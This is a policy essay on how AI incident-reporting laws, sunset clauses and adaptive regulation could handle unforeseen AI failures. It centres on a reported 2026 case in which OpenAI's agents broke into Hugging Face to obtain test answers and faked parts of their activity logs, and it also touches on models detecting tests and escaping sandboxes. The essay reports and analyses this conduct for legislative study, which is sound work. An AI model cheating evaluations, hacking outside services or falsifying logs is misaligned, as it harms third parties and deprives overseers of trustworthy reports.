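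The break-in may be an example, because according to LawAI, public data does not show whether the unreleased model mainly responsible took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. LawAI recommends that California attach the reporting duty to the developer instead, so that a company with one frontier model would have to report incidents involving any of its general-purpose models.

### What California and New York require companies to report

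*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. California began requiring them when SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, enacted in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. A similar Illinois law, signed ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, also requires outside audits (Dunne, 2026).

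The three states define a "critical safety incident" identically. A developer must report one if:

- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
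- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

California allows 15 days for most reports, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours.

The break-in caused no known injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine each element of that category in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The models arguably deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen answers, although they may simply have used every available means to solve the task. The exclusion for evaluations probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. KQED's statement that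 the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation therefore seems too broad. The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest element to satisfy, because stealing test answers is very different from causing mass casualties.

A state official told a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Later that month, outside investigators reported that some of the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That makes the case for deception much stronger than it was when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, but it doesn't settle whether catastrophic risk had increased.

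Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. The bill would have required reports of incidents in which a model acted autonomously in ways that no user had requested, or in which a developer's controls failed critically, and both descriptions fit the break-in well. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection as under SB 53.

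New York's original bill had a similar list. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that an amendment signed in March 2026 brought New York's law into line with California's. So New York dropped a definition that would have fit the break-in better, four months before the break-in happened.

Even when an incident qualifies, the report gives California little information. According to LawAI, a developer only has to give the date of the incident, the reason it must be reported, whether the model was in internal use, and a "short and plain" account of events. The EU asks for much more, including the chain of events and a root cause analysis, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

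State legislators had anticipated this type of failure, since their laws mention both loss of control and deception. Their mistake was to require serious harm or evidence of catastrophic risk before a company had to tell anyone. That may have been a political compromise more than a lack of foresight, because KQED reports that Wiener's second bill became law only after changes to overcome industry opposition.

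### How much evidence should come first?

Opponents of SB 1047 argued that it regulated dangers nobody had observed. Representative Zoe Lofgren and seven other members of Congress from California urged Newsom to veto it, arguing that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. The investor Martin Casado wanted lawmakers to rely on existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of other computer systems. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* later praised SB 53 for "building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms".

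The concern is reasonable because a rule against an imagined danger imposes burdens immediately, and the danger may turn out to be different or not to exist. Compute thresholds show how quickly an early guess can become outdated.

Casper and colleagues reply that governments will not automatically get the evidence by waiting, because companies hold most of it and choose what to release. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. An absence of harm can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and engineers neglected warnings partly because of that record.

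Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI systems, from *process* regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the label concerns process. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since these produce the missing evidence. They propose 15 measures, including model registration, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. By their count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of them and the United States one.

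Events since then partly support them. OpenAI disclosed the break-in without a clear legal duty to do so, but it set limits on the outside investigators. Mission Local reports that the investigators could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked. The German wiki incident took place in May, and the public learned of it from a Reuters report in September.

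However, Casper and colleagues go too far in calling their 15 measures "fully risk-agnostic". They credit the EU with a full incident-reporting requirement, but the EU's definition of a serious incident may leave out a model that hacks another company. A process rule still needs a trigger, and whoever writes it has to guess what will matter. A badly designed process rule can also discourage companies from looking for evidence. SB 53 requires large developers to summarize for the state any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, so a company can report less by doing fewer assessments.

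The California report takes a middle position. Newsom commissioned it in the month he vetoed SB 1047, and it neither supports nor opposes particular bills. Bommasani and colleagues borrow the term "evidence dilemma" from an international scientific report to describe the problem that early measures may prove useless, but waiting may leave society unprepared if capabilities jump. They propose counting more things as evidence, including simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries. They point out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great harm without watching one explode. They recommend greater transparency, outside assessment and reporting of adverse events, so that later laws can be based on better information.

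This approach seems to have identified the right danger. In a June 2025 report, Bommasani and colleagues noted growing evidence that models exploit loopholes in their objectives and can often tell when someone is testing them. They called the effects "currently benign" but warned that they might foreshadow future harm. Thirteen months later, OpenAI's models broke into another company to cheat on a test. Wiener had rewritten SB 53 to draw on the report's recommendations, according to *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, but the law's reporting threshold was so high that it didn't clearly cover the behavior the report had warned about.

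The two camps are closer than their rhetoric suggests. Casper and colleagues criticise a 2024 article, also led by Bommasani, for demanding strong evidence, but it did so only for "highly committal" policies. Both sides can therefore accept a duty to report before anyone has proved a catastrophic risk. It is harder for them to agree on rules that stop a company from building or releasing something, and the break-in doesn't settle that disagreement. Wiener says the critics were wrong to dismiss his warnings as science fiction. He has a point about loss of control, but the mass casualties that Lofgren doubted have not occurred.

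### Which early rules need the least guessing?

The rule that best fit the break-in comes from European and British data protection law, which was not written for AI. A company must generally notify the regulator of a personal data breach within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) concludes that the analysis is the same when the attacker is an AI agent. The EU adopted this law in 2016, and its drafters did not need to foresee autonomous hackers because the duty depends on what happened to the data, not on who took it. But the law applies only to personal data, and it puts the duty on the company that held the data. It could have required Hugging Face to report the break-in, but it would not have required OpenAI to explain how its models got out.

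A reporting rule for AI developers could work similarly if it depended on events that anyone can observe. LawAI proposes that California require a report whenever a model circumvents its developer's controls or someone steals the weights of an unreleased model, even if no harm results. This would avoid disputes over whether a model "intended" to deceive. LawAI also lists autonomous cyberattacks, which looks like a lesson from 2026, but it adds near misses and anything else the developer considers important to public safety. That last category covers incidents nobody predicted, though it relies on the company's honesty.

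Regular reports require even less guessing, because they are due whether or not anything has gone wrong. But the reports need minimum standards, which SB 53 mostly lacks. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Investigative powers and whistleblower protections are flexible too, because officials and employees can use them for a failure nobody anticipated.

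Rules that require a particular safeguard or prohibit a particular capability depend most on correct predictions. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. But Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) objects that SB 53 requires companies to disclose their intentions but not to show that their safeguards work. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, a report afterwards would be of little use, so a substantive rule might be worth adopting even though its details could be wrong.

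In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a first step that will produce evidence for later policies, but they say California still needs to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. In the RubyGems episode in May, OpenAI's agents were already acting against an outside service. If the company had been required to report that promptly, regulators and other developers could have had several weeks' warning before the break-in at Hugging Face, although someone would still have had to act on it.

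## Can an expiry date correct a hasty rule?

An expiry date can end a bad law or force a vote on changing it, but legislators may still ignore what they have learned since it passed. In the best-known American cases, renewal depended at least as much on leaks, elections and unrelated disputes as on evidence about whether the law had worked. Expiry is a better remedy for an overreaction than for an overfit rule, because letting an overfit rule lapse removes protection against one kind of incident without adding any against the others.

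### Who has to find the votes

A permanent US law stays in force until its opponents get a repeal through both houses of Congress and past the president. A law with a sunset clause expires unless its supporters get a renewal through the same process. Gersen (2007) notes in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if nobody acts, but that this difference matters a great deal because passing any legislation is so difficult.

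Most bills in the Senate need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so 41 can block one. A law with between 41 and 59 supporters is therefore safe from repeal if it is permanent. If it has an expiry date, it expires unless someone attaches the renewal to a bill that has to pass.

The idea dates back at least to the US Constitution, which forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended that limit, arguing that it would make legislators keep reconsidering whether they needed an army and give the opposition regular chances to warn the public.

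An expiry date can cover a whole law or only its most doubtful provisions. When Congress passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 2001, it set an expiry date for about half of the new powers and made the rest permanent. Legislators can also require a review on a fixed date without letting anything expire. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, preferred such reviews for regulatory programmes because he feared that a minority in Congress could use an expiry date to destroy a programme that most members supported. But if Congress ignores the review's findings, the old rule stays in force.

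### A second look after five years

Romano proposes that laws passed in a financial crisis should expire after five or six years unless Congress renews them. By then, economists should know more about what caused the crisis and what the law has done. She doubts that an expiry date is enough by itself, because legislators will have moved on to other problems and may renew the law without reviewing it.

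She therefore wants the original law to state the criteria for judging it. For the Dodd-Frank Act, one criterion would be whether banks had become safer, and another might be whether small businesses had to pay more for credit. For a law on AI incident reporting, a comparable test might be how many serious incidents companies reported to regulators before the press covered them.

A panel of independent experts from outside government would apply the criteria and recommend whether Congress should renew, revise or repeal the law. Congress and the president would appoint the panel, and a fee on the industry could pay for it. If the responsible committees did not act on the recommendation by a set date, the full House and Senate would vote on it. To answer Breyer's worry about legislative minorities, Romano suggests limiting debate on the renewal, as Congress does for some budget bills, so that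 41 senators could not block it.

Congress may be able to avoid the guaranteed vote. Kysar (2011) argues in *Lasting Legislation* that Congress makes and enforces its own procedural rules, so it can evade them whenever the political pressure is strong enough. She shows that it has repeatedly done so with its budget rules. A Congress that did not want to vote on an AI law could change the timetable or ignore it.

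Gersen argues more generally that temporary laws help legislators get information. If legislators are likely to be wrong the first time, a second decision made with more evidence is more likely to be right. Some of the fear after a vivid event can also subside before Congress makes a long-term commitment. Lobbyists who know they will have to return in a few years have more reason to tell the truth, because legislators can punish them later for lying. Gersen compares temporary laws to venture capital, in which investors pay a new company in stages and can stop if it disappoints them. He concludes that temporary laws should be the normal response to newly recognised risks.

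He also sees several ways this can go wrong. Legislators may scrutinise a law less carefully because it is temporary, or ignore the new evidence when it arrives. Companies may respond differently to a law they expect to end. A developer that must spend a lot to secure its test environment may do the minimum if the duty could lapse in a year. Reviewers would then see little improvement and conclude that the duty was useless, although a permanent one might have worked.

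### The Patriot Act and the phone records

In March 2006 Congress made most of the Patriot Act's expiring powers permanent. It kept an expiry date for two of them. One let investigators obtain "any tangible thing", such as business records, that was relevant to an intelligence investigation, and the other allowed wiretaps that followed a suspect from phone to phone. Congress also kept an expiry date for a power it had added in 2004, which allowed surveillance of foreigners suspected of terrorism without proof that they belonged to a group.

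*Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) lists eight extensions of the provisions' original deadline, 31 December 2005. Congress moved it to February 2006, December 2009, February 2010, February 2011, May 2011, June 2015, December 2019 and finally March 2020. Four of the extensions lasted about three months or less, which left little time to study the provisions.

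When Congress extended the power in 2006, it required investigators to show reasonable grounds for believing that the records were relevant, and it allowed only three senior FBI officials to approve requests for library records. That same year, a secret court approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Congress renewed the power four times between 2009 and 2011, but these regular reviews achieved little because the public and many members of Congress did not know how the government was using the power.

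In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed to the press that the agency was collecting phone records in bulk. A government oversight board then reported that it had not found a single case in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In November 2014 a bill to end bulk collection won 58 votes in the Senate, two short of the 60 it needed. But the powers that allowed the collection were due to expire at the start of the following June, so senators who wanted to keep them could no longer do so by blocking reform. The powers lapsed for a day, and then the Senate passed a similar bill, the USA FREEDOM Act, by 67 votes to 32.

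This case is the best evidence here that an expiry date can help correct a law. Congress was also under pressure from a federal appeals court ruling in May 2015 that the law did not authorise bulk collection. But the deadline gave reformers a way to use the evidence that the leak had supplied.

The expiry in 2020 had much less to do with evidence about the three powers. They lapsed on 15 March, and *Government FISA Authorities Sunset With No Clear Path For Reauthorization* (2020) describes the lapse as overlooked amid a rush of coronavirus legislation. *House Expected to Consider Senate-Amended FISA Reauthorization Bill on May 27* (Klitenic and Serafino, 2020) reports that the Senate passed an amended renewal that May and sent it back to the House. President Trump, angry about the FBI's surveillance of a former campaign adviser under a different part of the law, threatened a veto, and House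 leaders dropped the vote. The powers still applied to investigations that had begun before the deadline.

### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies without a separate court order for each person. Congress created it in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The agencies also collect messages that Americans send to the foreign targets, and critics want the FBI to get a warrant before searching for those messages.

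The 2024 renewal wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures for such searches into law. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the FBI's count of searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. Some of that fall probably came from procedures the FBI adopted before Congress required them. Still, an agency that knows its powers are about to expire has a good reason to improve its record.

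In 2026 the process for renewing the surveillance powers broke down. Trump wanted an 18-month extension without changes, but twenty House Republicans blocked it, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Congress punts on surveillance powers after failing to authorize a long-term extension* (2026). Congress passed a short extension in April and then another of 45 days, which the House approved by 261 votes to 111 (Michigan Public, 2026). Members seemed to be moving towards a three-year renewal with moderate reforms.

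Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting head of the intelligence agencies. Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports that Democrats refused to renew Section 702 while Pulte was in line for the job. Trump also opposed any extension that Congress did not link to an election bill, according to ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension* (2026). Section 702 expired on 12 June, and Congress still had not restored it in early December. Members of both parties hoped to do so before the new Congress met, possibly through the annual defence bill.

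Neither dispute was about whether Section 702 worked. The choice of an intelligence chief is relevant to whether Congress should trust the government with such a power, but an election bill is not. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* blames Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on serious reforms. Romano's guaranteed vote should prevent that kind of obstruction.

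The evidence was also hard to judge. The government said that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relied on information collected under Section 702. Officials might be able to get some of that information in other ways, so the figure doesn't measure how much they would lose without the power.

The lapse did not stop the surveillance. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that existing orders continue until their own expiry dates. According to the Brennan Center, the court approved the latest year of collection on 17 March 2026, so it can continue until March 2027. This grace period reduces the danger of a sudden gap, but it also removes much of the pressure on Congress to agree. The executive branch can also respond to a lapse. Six days before the deadline, two senior Republican senators urged the administration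 to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

### The assault weapons ban

In 1994 Congress passed a ten-year ban on the manufacture and sale of certain semi-automatic guns and of magazines that held more than ten rounds. The ban named some guns and covered others that had particular combinations of features, such as a folding stock and a bayonet mount. Manufacturers removed the listed features and sold otherwise similar guns, so the definition had much the same weakness as a rule overfit to one design.

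A 2004 study for the Justice Department found that renewing the federal assault weapons ban would probably have a small effect on gun violence at best. It also found that ten years had been too short to judge the ban's effect firmly, because people could still legally buy the millions of large magazines made before it. Legislators could therefore have used the study equally well to argue for a better definition of assault weapons or for letting the ban lapse.

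In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to attach a ten-year extension of the federal assault weapons ban to a bill that would have protected gun makers from lawsuits. The bill's original supporters then turned against it, and the Senate rejected the amended bill by 90 votes to 8. The House never voted on renewal, and the ban expired on 13 September, seven weeks before a presidential election. Gersen cites a news report that attributed the outcome to lobbying by the National Rifle Association and election-year politics. If the ban had been permanent, the same 52 senators could have blocked its repeal.

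### The state reviews

In the late 1970s, 35 American state legislatures adopted sunset laws to review government agencies that many people considered wasteful. Under these laws, an agency would close unless the legislature voted to keep it. These reviews resemble Romano's proposal more closely than the federal cases do, because legislatures set up a regular process for collecting evidence instead of simply waiting for a deadline.

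Romano finds the record mildly encouraging. Legislatures closed some minor agencies but no major ones, and researchers found that many of the surviving agencies ran better afterwards. But the reviews took a lot of time and money, and several states gave them up, especially where legislators worked only part-time. More than twenty states still had some form of active review when she wrote in 2014. She proposes an expert panel partly to take this work off legislators.

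Kysar looks at the same period and concludes nearly the opposite, that sunset clauses did not work well as a way to review policy. The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. The results were poor if the purpose was to close useless agencies, but better if it was to make agencies explain themselves and fix some of their problems. Romano admits that the research is limited and mostly qualitative, so it cannot show how much the agencies would have improved without the threat of closure.

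### Who gains from a deadline?

Gersen found that Congress extends some expiring laws, lets others lapse and rewrites others, which weakens the objection that renewal is routine. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers despite extensive evidence that the credit had little or no effect on hiring, but it let a tax break for employers' legal-service plans end in 1992. When the Superfund programme for cleaning up waste sites came up for renewal, Congress rewrote it extensively in 1986. Nobody had yet counted how often each result occurs, so these examples cannot show what would typically happen to an AI law.

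*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that the renewal of a temporary law depends mainly on whether key legislators can accept the permanent law that would apply without it, and less on the temporary law's own content. For example, if a temporary federal AI law that overrides state laws expired, the state laws could apply again, so companies that disliked the federal law might still lobby to renew it.

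Kysar's main worry is that each time a provision is due to expire, the companies that benefit from it have to lobby again, and legislators can collect campaign contributions from them again. In tax law, where Congress uses expiry dates partly to make tax cuts look cheaper, 18 provisions were due to expire in 1990 and 69 in 2010. Gersen thinks that repeated meetings with legislators make lobbyists more honest, but Kysar replies that they may also make legislators more loyal to the lobbyists. She accepts that her objections are weaker for laws passed in an emergency, which is the kind at issue here.

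She also points out that Congress can correct a permanent law at any time. Her example is a 1993 law that barred foreigners with HIV from entering the United States, which Congress amended in 2008 after scientific opinion had changed. But that correction took fifteen years, so the example supports Romano's complaint about lock-in at least as much as it supports her point.

John Coffee, who defends crisis laws, warns that by the time of the renewal the public will have lost interest but the industry will still be lobbying. He would let the agencies that enforce the law correct its mistakes. Romano replies that a public review by Congress is harder for an industry to control than quiet decisions inside an agency. She adds that businesses often disagree among themselves, and that unions, pension funds and trial lawyers constantly lobby against them. Agencies do not reliably fix mistakes either.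 Congress had to pass a law to exempt the smallest companies from one expensive requirement of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, eight years after the act was passed.

The record fits Coffee's warning fairly well. Congress renewed tax breaks that benefited organised groups and surveillance powers that the intelligence agencies wanted, but it did not renew a gun law that a powerful lobby opposed. An AI safety law would resemble the gun law, because a few wealthy companies would bear most of its costs while the public shared the benefit. These are only a few cases, though, and none of the federal ones had fixed criteria, an independent panel and a guaranteed vote. They test plain expiry dates rather than Romano's full proposal, which might do better.

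Expiry dates can also make it hard for companies to plan. Romano thinks this matters little in finance, where five years is longer than most plans. The federal agency that regulates futures markets began in 1974 with an expiry date, and the industry still kept inventing new products. She accepts that drug development takes longer. AI falls in between, since companies release new models every few months but data centres take years to build and pay for. A reporting duty that might lapse should not deter a company from building a data centre, but uncertainty about whether it will still need a licence might.

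Legislators may resist expiry dates because, as Romano observes, they do not want a later Congress to undo their work, especially if the law carries their names. The Patriot Act had an expiry date partly because its sponsors needed the votes of members of both parties who were uneasy about it. An expiry date can therefore help a doubtful law pass, which is useful if the law is a reasonable guess, but it can also help a bad law pass.

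### Expiry dates in AI laws

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, which required some businesses to disclose when customers were dealing with generative AI, took effect in May 2024 and was due to expire a year later. In March 2025 the legislature extended it to July 2027 and narrowed the disclosure duty, mainly to cases where a customer asks or the conversation involves high-risk matters such as medical or financial advice. The deadline led to a revision, but a year was hardly long enough to measure what the disclosures had achieved, and it is unclear whether the narrowing owed more to evidence or to complaints from business.

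At the federal level, expiry dates have appeared mostly in proposals to limit state regulation of AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 proposed to override state laws for three years. These time limits were partly meant to reassure people who feared that Congress would block state laws and never replace them.

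The FRONTIER Act puts time limits only on its emergency orders. This restricts how long one official's mistake can last, but it doesn't require Congress to reconsider the law itself.

### How long is five years in AI?

Five or six years may suit banking, but AI could change enormously in that time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its tasks, which are mostly software. At that rate, it would double about 7 times in two years and about 17 times in five.

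The table is an illustration and not a forecast. The last column shows what would happen if the doubling time were twice as long.

| Time until expiry | Doublings at 3.6 months each | Growth in task length | Growth if each doubling took 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6.7 | About 100 times | About 10 times |
| 3 years | 10 | About 1,000 times | 32 times |
| 5 years | 16.7 | About 100,000 times | About 320 times |

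The best public models could complete tasks of up to about 27 hours in METR's tests. A hundredfold increase would take that to 2,700 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. The five-year figure would be well over a thousand years of work. Nobody could test that, and the trend or the measure will probably break down first. Even on the slower assumption, the models at a five-year review would be very different from those legislators had in mind. Much of the evidence about how the law had worked would come from obsolete models.

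A short interval also has drawbacks. A two-year limit would have ended the Dodd-Frank Act before regulators had written most of its rules. Ten years was too short to measure the effect of the assault weapons ban. AI companies can change their practices faster than gun owners replace their magazines, but catastrophes are rare, so two years without one would be weak evidence that a law had prevented any. A two-year law passed in spring 2027 would also come up for renewal in spring 2029, just after a presidential election and perhaps during an unrelated political dispute.

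These problems are smaller if only the provisions most likely to become outdated expire. A threshold based on computing power, or a required method for isolating test environments, could lapse after two years. A duty to report incidents depends less on current technology and produces the evidence a review would need, so giving it an expiry date would do more harm. If Congress sets an expiry date for a safeguard, it could let existing duties continue for some months after a lapse, as it did with surveillance orders. A dispute over an appointment would then not leave dangerous models without any rules.

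## Can a rule be built to update itself?

Legislators can write a rule that officials must keep testing against new evidence, an approach called adaptive regulation, but governments have rarely done so. An expiry date only forces a vote, whereas adaptive regulation is also meant to supply new evidence. It works best when a rule's details have become outdated. It helps less when a rule is overfit, because officials can usually adjust the existing rule but can't replace it with one about a different danger.

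### What makes a rule adaptive

*Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) sets two conditions for planned adaptation. The government must commit in advance to re-examining a rule from scratch, and it must make a systematic effort to gather new facts for that re-examination. Many programmes meet only one condition. Some study the effects of their rules but never change them, while others repeal rules without studying them.

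*Instrument Choice for Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies*, by Bennear and Wiener, defines adaptive regulation similarly, as using data to learn and adjust policy over time. The definition includes rules that change automatically. Their example is a carbon market in the north-eastern United States, which releases extra permits from a reserve if the price rises too far. An automatic rule reacts faster than a regulator can, but only in ways its drafters foresaw. Bennear and Wiener therefore suggest automatic rules for cases where there is already enough data to set the thresholds.

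The full cycle has four steps. The drafters state the assumption behind the rule in a form that evidence could refute. Someone collects the data needed to test it. The rule sets a date or a measurable event that starts a revision, and gives a named body both the duty to respond and the legal power to make changes.

The first step is the most useful against overfitting, because it makes drafters say which features of the incident they think mattered. In the invented bank theft, the email rule was based on the assumption that hidden instructions arrive by email. If the drafters had written that down, a single report of an instruction hidden in an invoice would have shown that the rule was too narrow.

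### The main instruments

The simplest way to keep a rule current is to schedule reviews of it. The Regulatory Review's *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (2021) explains that reviews should be more frequent where conditions change quickly and there is a lot to learn, and less frequent where each review costs more. Even a yearly review may be slow for AI, because at the pace METR reported, the length of task that models can complete grows about tenfold in a year. But frequent reviews take staff time and money. *Periodic Retrospective Review*, a draft recommendation from ACUS, the US agency that advises on administrative procedure, warns that some rules are poor candidates for repeated review because they are unlikely to need changing.

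A rule can include a trigger that starts a revision when a specified event occurs, such as a third serious incident within a year. This avoids unnecessary reviews in quiet periods. But companies that know the trigger may try to stay just below it, and a trigger based on harm starts a revision only after people have been hurt.

Legislators can also delegate the power to change specified parts of a law, usually numbers or technical lists. Network Law Review's *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* recommends keeping liability and fundamental rights in the law itself while letting technical thresholds, such as limits on computing power, change through secondary rules. But legislators have to guess which parts will need changing.

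In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. This lets the regulator see how the technology behaves before deciding how to regulate it. The EU's AI Act requires sandboxes, and *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) presents them as a basis for this kind of learning. But participation is usually voluntary, so the regulator may learn more about small companies that want its advice than about the developers of the most dangerous models.

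An if-then commitment requires a developer to add a specific safeguard before going further if tests show that its model has a specific dangerous capability. AI companies have made such commitments voluntarily. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter security and misuse protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. No such attack had happened, so this safeguard could not have been overfit to one. But a company can rewrite its commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

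An article in the JOLT Digest, an online publication of Harvard's law and technology journal, proposes a statutory version, in which legislators pass laws now that apply only if AI has particular effects. The company could not rewrite the terms of such a law. But a law triggered by effects starts later than one triggered by a capability.

### One rule through the cycle

Suppose Congress passes a law on testing how well AI agents can hack. Developers may run these tests in an approved type of isolated software environment. The law includes the assumption that an agent will escape from such an environment in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts (an invented figure).

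To collect data, an independent laboratory runs each new model through 3,000 trials in a decoy environment with no real connection to the outside. Developers must also report any escapes and near misses in their own tests.

Congress then has to choose the trigger. If the true escape rate is *r*, the probability of at least one escape in 3,000 independent trials is 1 − (1 − *r*)^3000. The table compares a trigger of one escape with a trigger of three.

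| True escape rate | Chance of at least one escape | Chance of at least three escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 58% |
| 3 in 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 99% |

The one-escape trigger almost always catches a model at the limit, but it also raises a false alarm for about a quarter of models that are ten times safer than the limit. The three-escape trigger causes few false alarms but misses 42% of models at the limit. Congress could use both. After one escape, the regulator would have to investigate within 60 days, and after three, the developer would automatically have to test that model on physically separate computers until the investigation ended.

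The rule can become stricter and then looser without a vote in Congress. Suppose a new model escapes four times, always through the service that lets it download software. The developer must immediately move its tests to separate computers. The regulator investigates and removes download services from the approved type of environment. A year later, another company designs a safer service, the laboratory records no escapes in 3,000 trials, and the regulator approves the new service.

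The data could mislead the regulator, because models can often detect a test. A model might stay inside the decoy but later escape from a real test, and the developer's incident reports would then be the only warning.

The cycle would also improve only containment. Escape trials would never show that a model can help someone make a pathogen. A regulator could discover that only if the statute also required it to look for dangers the rule doesn't cover, and it would need broader powers to act on what it found.

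Learning from data is a poor strategy when the first data point could be a catastrophe. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends adaptive regulation as the default for emerging technologies, but for extreme risks it suggests working through scenarios so that officials can imagine a disaster before it happens.

### How often governments have done it

McCray and colleagues looked for planned adaptation in US federal regulation, mainly of health, safety and the environment. They used a legal survey, interviews and government-wide reform programmes to assemble 32 initiatives that reportedly involved revising existing rules, then checked whether each had happened and had led to substantive changes. More than half failed that test. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that anyone had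 kept them. They also could not confirm that the Federal Aviation Administration had carried out its plan to ask the public to nominate the agency's three worst rules.

Other initiatives failed because they separated studying rules from changing them. The road safety agency published a series of studies on how its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which the agency had used those studies to adjust a rule.

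Five of the 32 passed:

- national standards for air pollutants;
- aviation safety, where the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes;
- monitoring of drugs after they go on sale;
- recommended nutrient intakes for people;
- nutrient requirements for animals.

Five out of 32 is a generous count. McCray and colleagues call the drug programme a weak form of planned adaptation, partly because busy doctors had little incentive to report side effects, and the nutrition figures are mostly guidance. However, the search was informal and may have missed some programmes. It also covered only initiatives that somebody had already described as reviews, so the 32 don't represent ordinary rules. The share of ordinary rules that get such treatment is presumably much smaller.

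Presidents of both parties had ordered agencies to review their old rules since 1978, with little visible result. McCray and colleagues suggest that agencies resist because a rule is harder to enforce if companies expect it to change soon, an agency that reverses itself looks weak, and many agencies barely have the resources to write new rules. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) adds that agreement on a rule is often hard to reach, so institutions are reluctant to reopen it. Outside groups also push for revision less than one might expect. McCray and colleagues speculate that companies prefer a bad rule to a changing one, and that campaigners fear losing if they have to fight over the same rule repeatedly.

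Agencies rarely chose planned adaptation. Congress imposed the air-quality reviews on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). It also made the National Transportation Safety Board fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors on DC-10 airliners failed in flight and critics alleged that officials had resisted the board's recommendations. That law followed a specific failure, but it strengthened a body that could investigate all kinds of failure. By the time McCray and colleagues wrote, the board had made more than 10,000 recommendations, and the responsible authorities had carried out over 80% of them.

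### The air-quality reviews

The best-developed example is the EPA's limits on six common air pollutants. In a last-minute addition in 1977, Congress required the agency to review the science behind each limit every five years. EPA staff summarise the research, a committee of outside scientists checks the summary, and officials decide whether to propose a new limit.

The EPA often missed the five-year deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and a court ordered it to. But it completed reviews for all six pollutants, and tightened some limits and relaxed others.

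The reviews also changed what the EPA measured. Early rules on particulates dealt with visible smoke and counted all airborne particles. Studies then linked the health damage mainly to small particles, so the agency set a limit for those under 10 micrometres across, and later one for those under 2.5. Congress had paid for a ten-year research programme timed to inform the reviews. The shift from the smoke that worried the drafters to particles too small to see is the most encouraging evidence that an adaptive rule can move beyond its original focus.

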